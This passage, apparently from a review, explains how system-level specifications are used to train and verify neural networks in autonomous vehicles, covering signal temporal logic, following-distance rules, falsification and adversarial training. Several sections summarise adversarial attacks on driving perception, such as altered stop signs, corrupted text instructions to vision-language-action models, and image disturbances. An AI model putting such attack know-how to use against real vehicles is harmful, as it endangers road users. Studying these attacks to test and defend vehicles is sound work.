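# Using system-level specifications to train and verify the neural networks in autonomous systems

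## The control loop, its requirements and how networks are made robust

An autonomous vehicle senses its surroundings, decides how to move and acts on that decision without a human driver. Many such vehicles depend on neural networks, which are programs that learn their behaviour from examples. A perception network turns camera images into estimates, such as the distance to the car ahead. A control network turns those estimates, or the images themselves, into steering and braking commands. Each network is a component of a larger system, and passengers care about how the whole system behaves, such as whether the car keeps its distance and stays in its lane. But the engineers who train a network usually set requirements for the network alone, such as what share of images it must label correctly or whether a label must stay the same when the image changes slightly.

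A system-level requirement is a formal statement of how the whole vehicle must behave over time. Since about 2017, researchers in machine learning and formal methods (the branch of computer science that uses mathematical proof to reason about systems) have tried to use such requirements to determine which of the vehicle's neural network errors count as harmful, what the network trains on, and what a proof of safety has to show.

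### The emergency-braking car

Much of this work uses the same example, a car that brakes by itself when something blocks the road. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) simulates one. A camera photographs the road, and a neural network, the detector, classifies the picture as showing a vehicle or not. A controller combines that result with the car's speed and the distance to the obstacle and selects one of four modes: carry on, warn the driver, brake, or brake as hard as possible because a crash is now unavoidable. The brakes slow the car, and the camera takes its next picture from the car's new position. In this design, radar measures distances up to 30 m, so the detector matters only for obstacles farther away.

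Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, write one turn of this cycle as a single equation:

$$x(t+1) = f\big(x(t),\; g(h(x(t), e))\big)$$

The equation reads from the inside out. The state $x(t)$ contains the physical facts at step $t$, which for the braking car are its speed and its distance from the obstacle. The environment $e$ is whatever affects the sensors but isn't part of the vehicle's motion, such as light, fog and rain. Perception, $h$, consists of the camera and the detector. It takes the true state and the environment and returns an estimate. The controller $g$ takes only this estimate and returns a command to the throttle, brakes and steering. The dynamics $f$, the physics of the vehicle, turn the present state and the command into the next state. Engineers call this a closed loop because the next state goes back into $h$.

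Engineers have had good tools for $f$ and $g$ for decades. Miao and colleagues note that these tools would be enough if $h$ were perfect or had a known error bound. But nobody can write down how a trained detector responds to every image that fog and low sun can produce.

The loop also changes how much an error matters. Take a car travelling at 20 m/s whose camera delivers ten pictures a second. One missed obstacle delays braking by a tenth of a second, or 2 m of road, and the next picture shows the obstacle 2 m closer, perhaps close enough to recognise. Ten misses in a row delay braking by 20 m. The probability of ten misses in a row depends on whether the model lets the environment $e$ change during a run. In the equation above $e$ stays fixed, so a fog bank that causes one miss may cause a miss in every picture. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based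 Autonomy*, a 2025 paper, splits perception into a sensing step and an estimation step and draws a new environment at each step of the loop from an unknown probability distribution.

If a detector misses one picture in ten, ten straight misses have a one-in-ten-billion chance when the draws are independent, as in the 2025 model, but may be close to certain under fixed fog. Miao and colleagues leave the choice of what belongs in $e$ to experts, who name the dominant factors, and any guarantee then holds only for those factors.

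### Safe distance and lane keeping

The simplest requirement on the braking car is that its distance $d(t)$ from the obstacle never falls below 2 m:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(d(t) \ge 2\big)$$

$\mathbf{G}$, for "globally", means "always". The 2 m distance is a choice. In their 2017 braking study, Dreossi and colleagues used 5 m to explain the problem and zero, meaning no collision, in their Simulink experiment.

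A fixed limit takes no account of speed. A car following a lorry at 100 km/h with a gap of 3 m satisfies the requirement and is about to crash. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a limit that moves with speed. They work at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, and they call their set of rules responsibility-sensitive safety. Its minimum following distance is

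$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; v_r\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}\,a\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\,a)^2}{2\,b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\max}}\right)$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the time the rear car takes to react, and $a$ is its maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least $b_{\min}$. The front car brakes at a rate of at most $b_{\max}$. The first two terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before reacting, and the third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then. The last term is the front car's braking distance, which reduces the gap the rear car needs.

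For example, if both cars travel at 20 m/s, with a response time of 1 s, $a$ = 2 m/s², $b_{\min}$ = 4 m/s² and $b_{\max}$ = 8 m/s², the formula gives 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m. Halving the response time reduces the distance to about 40 m. Assuming that the front car can stop instantly removes the last term and raises the distance to 81.5 m, the same as for a stationary car ahead. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that such caution would rule out normal traffic, and they want regulators to set the parameter values.

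The gap can still drop below $d_{\min}$ while the front car brakes, so the rule also requires a response. The rear car may accelerate at no more than $a$ during the response time and must then brake at no less than $b_{\min}$ until the gap is safe again. If it has stopped, it must remain stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove, by induction over successive dangerous episodes, that a car obeying this rule never hits the car in front, provided the front car never brakes harder than $b_{\max}$ and never reverses. The requirement "always, $d(t) \ge d_{\min}(t)$" is stricter than the rule, because the rule allows the gap to drop below $d_{\min}$ if the rear car responds as required.

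The derivation of $d_{\min}$ requires $b_{\min}$ to be smaller than $b_{\max}$. The proof checks the gap only at the start and once both cars have stopped, and the gap is sure to be smallest at one of those moments only if this condition holds. *Towards a Complete Safety Framework for Longitudinal Driving* extends the model to rear cars with the better brakes, for which the formula can give too short a distance. For example, ignoring response time, a rear car braking at 8 m/s² from 20 m/s and a front car braking at 2 m/s² from 10 m/s both need 25 m to stop, so the formula gives a safe distance of zero. But the rear car gains 8.3 m on the front car before their speeds match, so it would hit the front car if the initial gap were smaller than that.

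Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, raise a more practical difficulty. Braking depends on the road, the vehicle and the weather, which can change during a hard stop. Allowing for the worst case can make the car drive far more cautiously, and in some situations no following distance guarantees safety. One can add that in a vehicle that relies on cameras, $d$ and $v_f$ are themselves estimates from perception, so the formula is only as reliable as the $h$ that produces them.

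Lane keeping is easier to state. With $c(t)$ for the car's offset from the lane centre and $L$ for the lane width, the requirement is

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(|c(t)| \le L/2\big)$$

Miao and colleagues count an offset of exactly half the lane width as unsafe, which differs from the formula only at that exact value. If $c$ refers to the middle of the car, the requirement is rather lax. In a lane 3.5 m wide, the side of a car 1.8 m wide reaches the line at an offset of 0.85 m, about half of the 1.75 m that the formula permits.

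### From a yes-or-no requirement to a margin

Both requirements can be written in signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004 for quantities that vary continuously over time. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) defines STL formulas as comparisons between a real-valued quantity and a threshold, combined using "not", "and" and "until". The operators "or", "always" and "eventually" are defined from these three. Each temporal operator can have a time window, so STL can express "the car comes to rest within 10 seconds" as easily as "the car never leaves its lane".

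A formula of this kind is true or false of a given run. STL also assigns the run a number, which Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, helped to establish. The number is positive when the run satisfies the requirement, negative when it violates it, and its size measures by how much. The literature calls it "robustness", an unlucky choice in a field where the word also means a network's resistance to altered inputs. "Satisfaction margin" avoids the clash. The rules, which Tumova and colleagues and *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) both give, are short:

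| Requirement | Satisfaction margin |
|---|---|
| value ≥ limit | value minus limit |
| value ≤ limit | limit minus value |
| not A | margin of A with its sign changed |
| A and B | the smaller of the two margins |
| A or B | the larger of the two margins |
| always A | the smallest margin of A over the time window |
| eventually A | the largest margin of A over the time window |

If the braking car approaches an obstacle and five successive distance readings are 12, 7, 4, 3 and 3.5 m, the margins against a limit of 2 m are 10, 5, 2, 1 and 1.5 m. The margin for "always" is the smallest of these, so the run has a margin of 1 m. If the fourth reading had been 1.2 m, the margin would have been −0.8 m and the run would have violated the requirement. If the car must also keep to its lane, and in the original run it drifts up to 1.2 m from the centre of a lane 3.5 m wide, the lane-keeping margin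 is 0.55 m. The conjunction of the two requirements takes the smaller margin, so it is also 0.55 m.

The margin lets an algorithm rank runs that all pass, and so move towards the ones that nearly failed. However, it depends only on the worst instant, so changing the first reading from 12 m to 9 m would not change it, which gives an optimiser little information. The margin also depends on the units used. If a third requirement limited speed in km/h, a run that broke the limit by 5 km/h would score −5 and look worse than one that missed the safe distance by a metre. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes remedies for both problems, including smooth approximations of the minimum and rescaling of the variables, though rescaling requires knowing each variable's range beforehand.

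### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

Work on making networks robust developed separately and focused on a different problem, adversarial examples. These are inputs that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a network err. In *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) express the main methods for finding them in a common form. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change to an image that makes the network output a chosen wrong label. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues found a method that needs less computation. They compute whether raising or lowering each pixel increases the loss, which measures how wrong the network is, and then shift every pixel by the same small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss.

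Adversarial training turns the attack into a teacher. Madry and colleagues gave it its best-known form in 2017. With $z$ for an image and $y$ for its correct label, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{(z,y)\sim D}\left(\max_{\delta \in S}\; L(\theta,\, z+\delta,\, y)\right)$$

The inner part is the attack, which finds the change $\delta$ in an allowed set $S$ that makes the loss $L$ as large as possible. The set $S$ commonly contains every change that alters no pixel by more than $\varepsilon$. The outer part is ordinary training, which adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to make that worst-case loss small on average over the data distribution $D$. In practice the inner maximum can't be computed exactly, so Madry and colleagues approximate it by taking repeated small steps that raise the loss, bringing the change back into $S$ whenever a step leaves it. They then train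 on the resulting images.

Set this beside the loop equation and most of the loop is missing. The loss depends on the network, an image and a label. The allowed set consists of changes to the network's input. There is no controller, no vehicle and no time. A detector that overlooks a car 200 m away can incur the same loss as one that overlooks a car at 20 m, although the braking car has ample room in one case and may have none in the other. And dusk, or a van parked at an angle, alters a great many pixels by far more than a typical $\varepsilon$, so these everyday changes fall outside $S$ altogether. (Experiments bear out that robustness of the network alone is not enough.)

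Seshia (2021), in *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, points out that the braking requirement contains neither the inputs nor the outputs of the network. He counts this as an advantage because nobody knows how to define "a car" formally in terms of pixels, whereas a distance between two objects is easy to define. However, the requirement alone does not specify the correct output for any particular image, so a training algorithm cannot use it as it stands.

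### Testing, falsification and proof

To check whether the finished car meets its requirement, engineers can test it, try to falsify the requirement, or try to prove it. These methods provide very different levels of assurance.

Testing means running the car, on the road or in a simulator, and recording what happens. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculated that when failures are rare, a test without failures is weak evidence of safety. Human drivers in the United States have a fatal accident roughly once in a million hours. An automated car with the same rate would still have about a 37% chance of driving a million hours, or 30 million miles at 30 miles an hour, without a fatal accident. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think the public will demand a rate a thousand times lower. Testing for that would take some 30 billion miles, which would have to be driven again after any change to the planning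 software. They were arguing for their own rule-based alternative, but the calculation does not depend on it.

Falsification is a search for a run that violates the requirement. Dreossi and colleagues defined it in 2017 as finding a starting state and a sequence of inputs that make the simulated system violate its STL formula. Such a pair is called a counterexample. When failures are rare, nearly all random runs miss them, so most tools minimise the satisfaction margin and stop when it drops below zero. A counterexample shows that the simulated car can violate the requirement, but failing to find one does not prove that the requirement always holds. Corso and colleagues note that confidence grows with further sampling, but that excluding every failure this way could take a prohibitive or even infinite number of samples. In the braking car example, a colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels can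 take $256^{1{,}800{,}000}$ values, a number with more than four million digits. Falsification also ignores how likely a failure is, so Corso and colleagues treat finding the most likely failure and estimating the overall probability of failure as separate tasks.

A proof shows that the system never reaches an unsafe state from any starting state and environment in a stated set. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about systems mixing software decisions with continuous motion, to verify that cars obeying the following-distance rule do not collide lengthwise. That proof covers control choices and motion, but not a detector that misjudges the gap. Including the detector is the hard part. Verifiers for small networks existed by 2017, but Corso and colleagues judged in 2020 that networks with millions of parameters were generally too large for them. Dreossi,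 Donzé and Seshia, whose simulated cars could include components of unknown design, wrote that one cannot expect to prove such systems correct, so they used falsification instead.

### The 2018 programme

The first full statement of how system-level requirements should shape work on networks came from Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*. "Semantic" here refers to what an image depicts, as opposed to its pixel values. They made four proposals:

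- Attacks should change things that can vary in the scene, such as the position of a car or the brightness of the day, before they turn to arbitrary pixels.
- The search should look for misclassifications that make the whole system violate its requirement, since many misclassifications do no harm.
- Training should draw on system-level requirements and counterexamples, so that the network learns to avoid errors that endanger the vehicle.
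- Networks should pass on their confidence along with each label, and both the controller and the people analysing the system should use it.

They still thought pixel-level attacks were worth studying wherever a real adversary might be at work. Their experiments were small and gave mixed results. In a later journal version, *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, Seshia, Jha and Dreossi kept the first two proposals and recast the others as using loss functions that incorporate system-level requirements and confidence, and adding counterexamples to the training data.

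The journal version also argues that pixel-level robustness is unnecessary against inputs that cannot lead to a system-level failure, so developers with limited computing power, as in embedded devices, should use it on the inputs that can. This argument holds if someone has shown that the neglected inputs are harmless, but a falsifier's failure to find a counterexample among them does not show this.

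## What robustness measured on the network alone misses

### Ten missed frames

Suppose the emergency-braking car relies only on its camera and approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s. It brakes at 8 m/s², so it needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 m to stop. The requirement adds a margin of 2 m, so the detector must find the obstacle from at least 27 m away. For simplicity, the controller in this example starts braking only at that distance and uses only the latest image.

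As before, the camera delivers ten pictures, or frames, a second, and the car travels 20 m while the detector misses ten in a row. If the misses start 50 m from the obstacle, the detector finds it in the next frame, at 30 m, and the car brakes in time. If they start at 35 m, the next frame comes at 15 m, and the car hits the obstacle at about 13 m/s.

Per-frame accuracy, the share of frames that the detector gets right, is the same for both runs. It is 80% if each approach supplies fifty frames from 100 m inwards. Accuracy can even rank a run that violates the requirement above one that satisfies it. A single miss at 27 m delays braking until 25 m, and the car comes to rest against the obstacle. That run violates the requirement with an accuracy of 98%, while the run with ten misses from 50 m satisfies it with 80%.

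Real classifiers make both kinds of error. Dreossi and colleagues (2018) moved a car around in synthetic road images and varied the brightness. The image classifier Inception-v3 failed on a car too far away to be a hazard and on a nearby car slightly on the wrong side of the road, where a miss could break the distance requirement.

The arithmetic above depends on the controller having no memory. If the car had detected the obstacle at 37 m and stored its position, it would have braked at 27 m whatever the next frames showed.

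### Stop signs in a complete driving system

Driving software usually has such a memory in its object tracker, which links detections of the same object across frames and keeps the object on its list for a while after the detector loses it. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured how much the tracker and the rest of the system change the outcome of an attack. They tested whether published attacks that alter a stop sign so that a detector overlooks it would make a car drive past the stop line.

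They printed full-size altered signs, filmed them on a real road from 45 m down to 4 m, and recorded how often each of four detectors found the sign in each of nine distance ranges. Then they ran a simulated car with a tracker, a planner from the Baidu Apollo driving software, and standard controllers. The simulation dropped detections at random to match the detection rates they had recorded on the road at each distance.

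The five combinations of attack and detector had success rates of 5%, 41%, 53%, 53% and 71% when measured on the detector alone. But the car never ran the stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph.

The attacks succeeded mostly while the car was still far from the sign, when the sign is small in the picture and missing it does no harm yet. At 30 mph the car needs about 15 m to stop. Under one of the attacks with a 53% success rate, the detector still found the sign in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 m. A tracker adds an object to its list after a few detections in a row and deletes it only after several misses in a row, so the sign was on the list before the car had to brake.

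The alteration accounts for only about five points of the highest success rate, 71%. That test used an older detector called YOLO v2, whose recorded miss rates for an ordinary stop sign average 66%, largely because it never found the sign, altered or not, beyond 20 m, where five of the nine distance ranges lie.

Wang and colleagues then designed attacks for the whole system. Across six combinations of detector and speed, the average violation rate rose from zero to about 70%, with individual results between 10% and 100%. For YOLO v2 at 25 mph, the violation rate went from 0% to 100%, while the component success rate rose only from 71% to 88%.

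The zeros are uncertain because each attack had only ten runs at each speed, and no violations in ten runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%. Dropping detections independently also makes long streaks of misses rarer than a lasting cause such as fog would, and a tracker deletes an object only after many consecutive misses. The result also doesn't carry over to other objects. When the same researchers tested an existing attack that hides pedestrians, before improving it, the simulated car hit the pedestrian in about 47% of runs.

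Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published attacks on four commercial car models. Of the 30 combinations of sign, attack and vehicle they tried, 28 had no effect, but in the other two the attack succeeded every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, against an average of 51.6% in the papers that had introduced the attacks. Some of that drop may be due to the manufacturers' networks rather than the systems around them, because the researchers had to prepare the attacks on publicly available networks and the attacks may not have worked on the manufacturers' own.

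Wang and colleagues identify another likely cause in the cars' software. Once a car detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and position until it has driven past, however long that takes. To hide a sign, an attack must therefore succeed in every frame that could trigger storage. If there are twenty such frames and one detection is enough, an attack with an independent 90% chance of working in each frame hides the sign from the car only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). When the researchers recalculated published results with this memory included, the success rates of some attacks fell from roughly 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even where the attacker knew the network.

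When an attack makes a non-existent sign appear, the same memory helps the attacker. One false detection is enough, so an attack that works in only 10% of frames succeeds against the car 88% of the time. A per-frame success rate can therefore understate the danger as badly as it can overstate it, and a developer can't correct for this without knowing how the rest of the car uses the detections.

### The price of adversarial training in robots

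Per-frame robustness may be a poor guide to safety, and training for it as a precaution has a drawback that may also appear only when the whole system is running.

In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) built a wheeled robot that follows a person from about one metre away. One network reads the person's gestures from a camera and switches the robot on or off. Another turns each laser rangefinder scan of 541 distances into one of seven movement commands. They trained several versions of each network and drove the robot through seven standard scenarios.

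They trained the following network under a safety constraint that forbids a forward command when something is very close in front. The training method computes guaranteed bounds on the network's output, so the finished network provably obeys the constraint. They made the constraint stricter in steps.

| Constraint trained into the following network | Validation accuracy | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
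| None | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| No forward command if three neighbouring rays read under 20 cm and the rest up to 3 m | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| The same, but one ray under 20 cm is enough | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| The same, with the remaining rays reading up to 4 m | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The network that completed every task could also fail the worst. Lechner and colleagues found an altered scan that made it command forward motion with a large object 10 cm ahead. The constrained networks were immune to this failure, but got stuck on ordinary tasks such as going round boxes or along a narrow hallway. At the two milder levels of constraint, they failed only while driving forward, close to the situations the constraint covers.

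The gesture network went through ordinary adversarial training, the worst-case objective described earlier. Without it, the network made two misreadings that switched the robot's mode over the seven scenarios. Training against changes of one brightness step per pixel (out of 255) also gave two, although validation accuracy fell from 98.4% to 92.8%. Training against changes of two steps gave 18, and accuracy fell to 71.9%. Even here, validation accuracy did not track the robot's behaviour, since the first drop in accuracy had no visible effect on the robot.

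The constraint in the table relates one laser scan to one command and leaves out the robot's speed, its path and whether it would hit anything, so this result isn't evidence against training with system-level requirements. The network also has to obey the constraint on every combination of readings within its limits, most of which no real room could produce. The experiment shows that a crude requirement on a component can make performance much worse. A requirement derived from the closed loop might do less harm or just as much, and this experiment can't show which. Lechner and colleagues also prove that errors will tend to fall outside the constrained region, but the proof adds little because it assumes that the worst loss inside the region ends up no higher than the training loss.

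In a follow-up study, *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) trained 456 models on three tasks, using larger networks and newer training methods. One task was a closed-loop driving test in which a network steered a simulated car from camera images. For each model and strength of adversarial training, they ran 400 drives, half in summer and winter conditions like those in the training data and half in autumn or at night. Most normally trained networks completed all 200 familiar drives without leaving the road. No network trained against large adversarial changes could drive safely, and adversarial training made every model worse in the unfamiliar conditions, particularly in autumn.

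Those drives included no attacker, so they measure how much robust training worsens ordinary driving but not how much it would help under attack. Lechner and colleagues conclude that the loss still outweighs the gain by an order of magnitude, but one of their results suggests otherwise. On the gesture task, the largest vision transformer (a type of image network, here with 304 million parameters) reached 88.9% accuracy on new images and 89.7% under attack after the most advanced adversarial training. With normal training, the same network reached 85.9% and 20.8%. The best normally trained network scored 94.1% on new images but was almost always wrong under attack. The gap in accuracy on new images had therefore narrowed to about five points. The driving networks had at most 7.7 million parameters, and it remains unknown whether much larger ones would do as well on the road.

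### End-to-end and vision-language-action models

The stop-sign car consisted of separate modules, so the rest of the system could compensate for the detector's errors. Many newer driving models have no separate detector. An end-to-end model turns sensor data into a planned path or into steering and braking commands. A vision-language-action model also takes in text, and some write out their reasoning before they plan. Because the network now makes up most of the system, one might expect network errors to coincide with system failures.

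The clearest test so far suggests that a model's written reasoning is a poor measure of how robustly it drives. *ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) studied two of NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, which produce both written reasoning and a path. It slightly corrupted the text instruction, as a poor speech-to-text system might, and left the camera images alone. On 195 recorded scenes, the corruptions changed the reasoning of the older model, Alpamayo 1, in 77% to 89% of cases, depending on which part of the reasoning was scored. In those cases, the rate of predicted collisions fell by 0.5 to 1.4 percentage points. The corruptions degraded the planned path in 34% of scenes, and in those scenes the collision rate rose by 5.8 points to 15.6%.

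The reasoning of the newer model, Alpamayo 1.5, changed less often, in 42% to 63% of scenes. But when it did change, collisions rose more consistently. The link between an internal error and a crash can therefore differ between versions of the same model.

Teymoorianfard and colleagues also ran 50 clips in a closed-loop simulator, where attacks on the path succeeded in 72% of clips for Alpamayo 1 and 48% for Alpamayo 1.5. The 72% can't be compared directly with the earlier 34%, because the two figures measure different things. On recorded scenes, an attack succeeded if any one of several corrupted instructions pushed the path error over a threshold. In the simulator, each step had a single random corruption, and an attack succeeded if the car strayed clearly farther than in its undisturbed run for a sustained period. Small errors can build up in a closed loop, but these figures don't show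 by how much. Straying also doesn't necessarily violate a requirement, although many of the successful attacks introduced new collisions, wrong-lane driving or departures from the road.

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) measured the driving directly. It disturbed the camera images of two end-to-end models, Transfuser and Interfuser, on a 1,130 m route in the CARLA driving simulator. The score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each offence, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting another vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. Strongly blurring every frame reduced Transfuser's score from 100 to 0.13 and Interfuser's from 74 to 1.5. Blurring one frame in eleven, about two a second, reduced Transfuser's score to 36, which corresponds to two collisions with other vehicles. Interfuser scored 70, close to its normal result.

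Only the very large drops in score mean much, because the test used a single route and apparently a single run for each setting, and one collision takes 40% off the score. Under one type of interference, Transfuser scored a perfect 100 when every fourth frame was bad but 21.6 when only every eleventh was. Interfuser sometimes did better under attack than without it, because it ran out of time on its undisturbed drive.

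Sahu and colleagues credit Interfuser's better performance to its safety controller, which restricts the commands that the network can issue. This explanation is plausible but not certain, because the two models differ in other ways too. If they are right, much of the robustness came from a part of the system outside the network. The controller also made Interfuser so cautious that it completed only 74% of the route on a normal drive.

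Some failures occur without any disturbed input. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) tested two end-to-end models, UniAD and VAD, in closed loop on more than 500 segments of real driving, with simulated traffic that cut in, braked suddenly or merged at speed. Both models drove notably worse than in steady traffic. Every image showed the scene accurately, so even strong robustness to small pixel changes would not have addressed the problem.

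Accuracy also doesn't measure delay. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, ran five types of attack on small physical cars moving at 1 to 2 m/s. Attacks that delayed or dropped frames barely changed the steering commands but made the car slower to respond. A model that reasons in text can also become slower to respond. Teymoorianfard and colleagues found that the time Alpamayo 1 took increased in direct proportion to the length of its reasoning. In the braking example, half a second of extra delay would move the last useful detection from 27 m to 37 m, even if every output were correct. Nguyen and colleagues measured steering deviation, processing time and frame rate but did not check a requirement such as staying in the lane, so their results don't show which of these effects would have mattered.

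### The security case for robust networks

There is still a serious argument for making the network robust: an attacker, unlike fog, might look for the weakest point in a braking system. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, review a decade of work on such attacks and describe adaptive ones, which are designed around a known defence. If a manufacturer protects only the inputs that lead to known violations, an adaptive attacker will try others. In the stop-sign study, for example, attacks that looked harmless at system level became dangerous once someone redesigned them with the system in mind.

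The same kind of weakness also appears across many driving tasks and models. Yan and Yin list attacks on sign recognition, vehicle detection, lane detection, laser scanning and the prediction of other cars' paths. Zeng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, report that imperceptible image changes degraded both vision-language-action models and modular end-to-end models, and that changes prepared on one model often worked on another. They trace this to the transformer, a type of network that the models share. A defence that repairs the shared weakness would help every vehicle that uses a transformer, unlike a finding about one car's braking distance, which helps only that car.

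The system around the network can change as well. In a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues, one of the original stop-sign attacks caused no violations at 35 mph when the car braked at 6 m/s². When they lowered the braking rate to 3.4 m/s², the same attack on the same detector caused violations in 20% of runs with one tracker setting and 50% with another. Violations increased because the lower rate lengthens the braking distance at 35 mph from about 20 m to 36 m, and at 36 m the attack nearly always worked. A software update for passenger comfort or a wet road could also lower a real car's braking rate. The manufacturer would then need to recheck everything it had learned about which errors are harmless.

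A robust network is easier to reuse for new tasks. Lechner and colleagues criticize adversarial training, but they cite earlier work in which adversarially trained image networks kept their robustness when engineers reused them this way.

Dreossi and colleagues anticipated part of this objection in 2018. They replied that researchers can prioritize scene changes and system-level failures without ignoring arbitrary pixel changes.

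This holds up well as advice on where to spend effort. Adversarial training has so far made robots somewhat worse at their ordinary tasks, which is a reason not to apply it evenly to every input. The security argument doesn't justify using per-frame success rates either. The attackers in the stop-sign study did far better once they stopped optimising for those rates, so a defender who keeps using them will misjudge which attacks to fear.

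The reply is weaker when an attacker adapts to the defence or the car changes. A ranking of errors is only as accurate as the model of the car used to produce it, and the braking test shows how quickly the ranking can go out of date. Developers who follow the 2018 advice would have to redo the ranking whenever the brakes, the tracker or the planner changes. They should also keep some general robustness to protect against errors they have wrongly ranked as harmless, though nobody has yet measured how much is enough.

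## Finding where a network's errors can break the requirement

Ranking a detector's errors by the harm they do would take far too long if developers ran every misread image through a full simulation of the car. In their 2017 braking study, Dreossi and colleagues proposed a faster method called compositional falsification. One program analyzes the car without its network to find the starting conditions in which an error could matter. A second program then tests the network only on images from those conditions.

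### Two imaginary detectors

To examine the car without its network, the first program uses two very simple stand-ins. For the braking car, the procedure has five steps:

1. Replace the detector with one that is always right. Simulate the car from many combinations of starting speed and distance, and record the set $U^{+}$ of combinations in which the requirement holds.
2. Replace the detector with one that is always wrong, and record the set $U^{-}$ in the same way.
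3. Subtract the second set from the first. The result, $U^{+} \setminus U^{-}$, is the region of uncertainty, where the car is safe if perception is always right and unsafe if it is always wrong.
4. Search the images that belong to this region for ones that the real network misreads.
5. Simulate the complete car, with its real network, on each misread image. A negative satisfaction margin confirms a counterexample.

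If the car starts outside $U^{+}$, it violates the requirement even with perfect perception, so the algorithm reports these starting states as failures without an image search.

A simplified car shows what the region looks like. Suppose that radar again covers only the last 30 m, and that the car brakes at 4 m/s² as soon as either radar or camera reports an obstacle. From a speed of $v$ it needs $v^2/8$ metres to stop. With the always-right detector, it avoids a collision if this is less than the starting distance $d$. With the always-wrong detector, it starts braking only at 30 m, so it must be able to stop within 30 m. For starts beyond radar range, the region of uncertainty is therefore

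$$30 \;\le\; \frac{v^2}{8} \;<\; d$$

For an obstacle 50 m away, errors in the camera's output can cause a crash only at speeds from 15.5 m/s up to 20 m/s. A slower car can stop using radar alone, and a faster one crashes regardless of the camera's output.

If a misread image is harmless in the full simulation, the algorithm updates the region and searches again. Dreossi and colleagues wrote in 2018 that this loop could end in a proof that the requirement holds, but only if the search finds no network errors and the system-level tool can prove that no counterexample exists. Their experiments fell far short of such a proof because they only sampled the starting conditions and the images.

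### Reducing an image to three numbers

The region of uncertainty is a set of speeds and distances, but the detector takes pixels as input. To connect the two, Dreossi and colleagues limited the search to pictures of one car on a two-lane desert road. They described each picture by three numbers between 0 and 1, for the car's sideways position, the car's distance and the picture's brightness. A scene generator turns the three numbers into a picture. For example, (0, 0, 0) gives a dark picture of a nearby car on the left, and (1, 1, 1) gives a bright picture of a distant car on the right. The user chooses how the distance number converts to distance in the simulation. The published examples all fit a scale on which 1 stands for 200 m and 0.2 for 40 m.

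They tried 1,000 combinations, spread evenly over the three dimensions. An ordinary grid of 10 × 10 × 10 points would also contain 1,000, but it would test only ten sideways positions, ten distances and ten levels of brightness. They used a lattice sequence instead, in which the $i$-th of $m$ points is

$$\left(\frac{i}{m},\; \{i\,\alpha_1\},\; \{i\,\alpha_2\}\right)$$

Here $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are irrational numbers, and the curly brackets denote the part after the decimal point. No two points share a value in any dimension, and the points still cover the space more evenly than random points would.

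For each point, the researchers generated the picture and recorded whether the network recognised the car. They interpolated between these results to build a simpler classifier that takes three numbers instead of 1.8 million colour values. Their algorithm compares the simpler classifier with the network on new pictures and adds samples until the two agree often enough, though this is not guaranteed to happen. The simpler classifier disagreed with AlexNet, an older image classifier, on 8.7% of 300 random pictures, and with Inception-v3 on 17.3%.

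These rates measure the approximations, not the networks. Inception-v3 recognised more of the cars than AlexNet did, but its approximation was worse. This may be because its errors were harder to predict from neighbouring points, since at least one was surrounded by correct results.

If the approximation wrongly marks a picture as misread, the only harm is a wasted simulation, because the last step uses the real network. But a picture wrongly marked as fine is never simulated, so a failure may go unnoticed. Also, only about 150 of the 1,000 samples in the braking experiment fall where an error could matter, because the camera matters only between 30 and 60 m, or 0.15 to 0.3 on the distance scale.

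The map of AlexNet's errors showed that the network usually recognised a car in either lane but often missed one in the middle of the road. Dreossi and colleagues suspected that its training data contained too few pictures of cars there.

### The braking results

The car in the Simulink model starts up to 60 m from a stationary vehicle, at a speed of up to 40 mph, and the requirement is that they never collide. The table lists the margins that Dreossi and colleagues reported for AlexNet.

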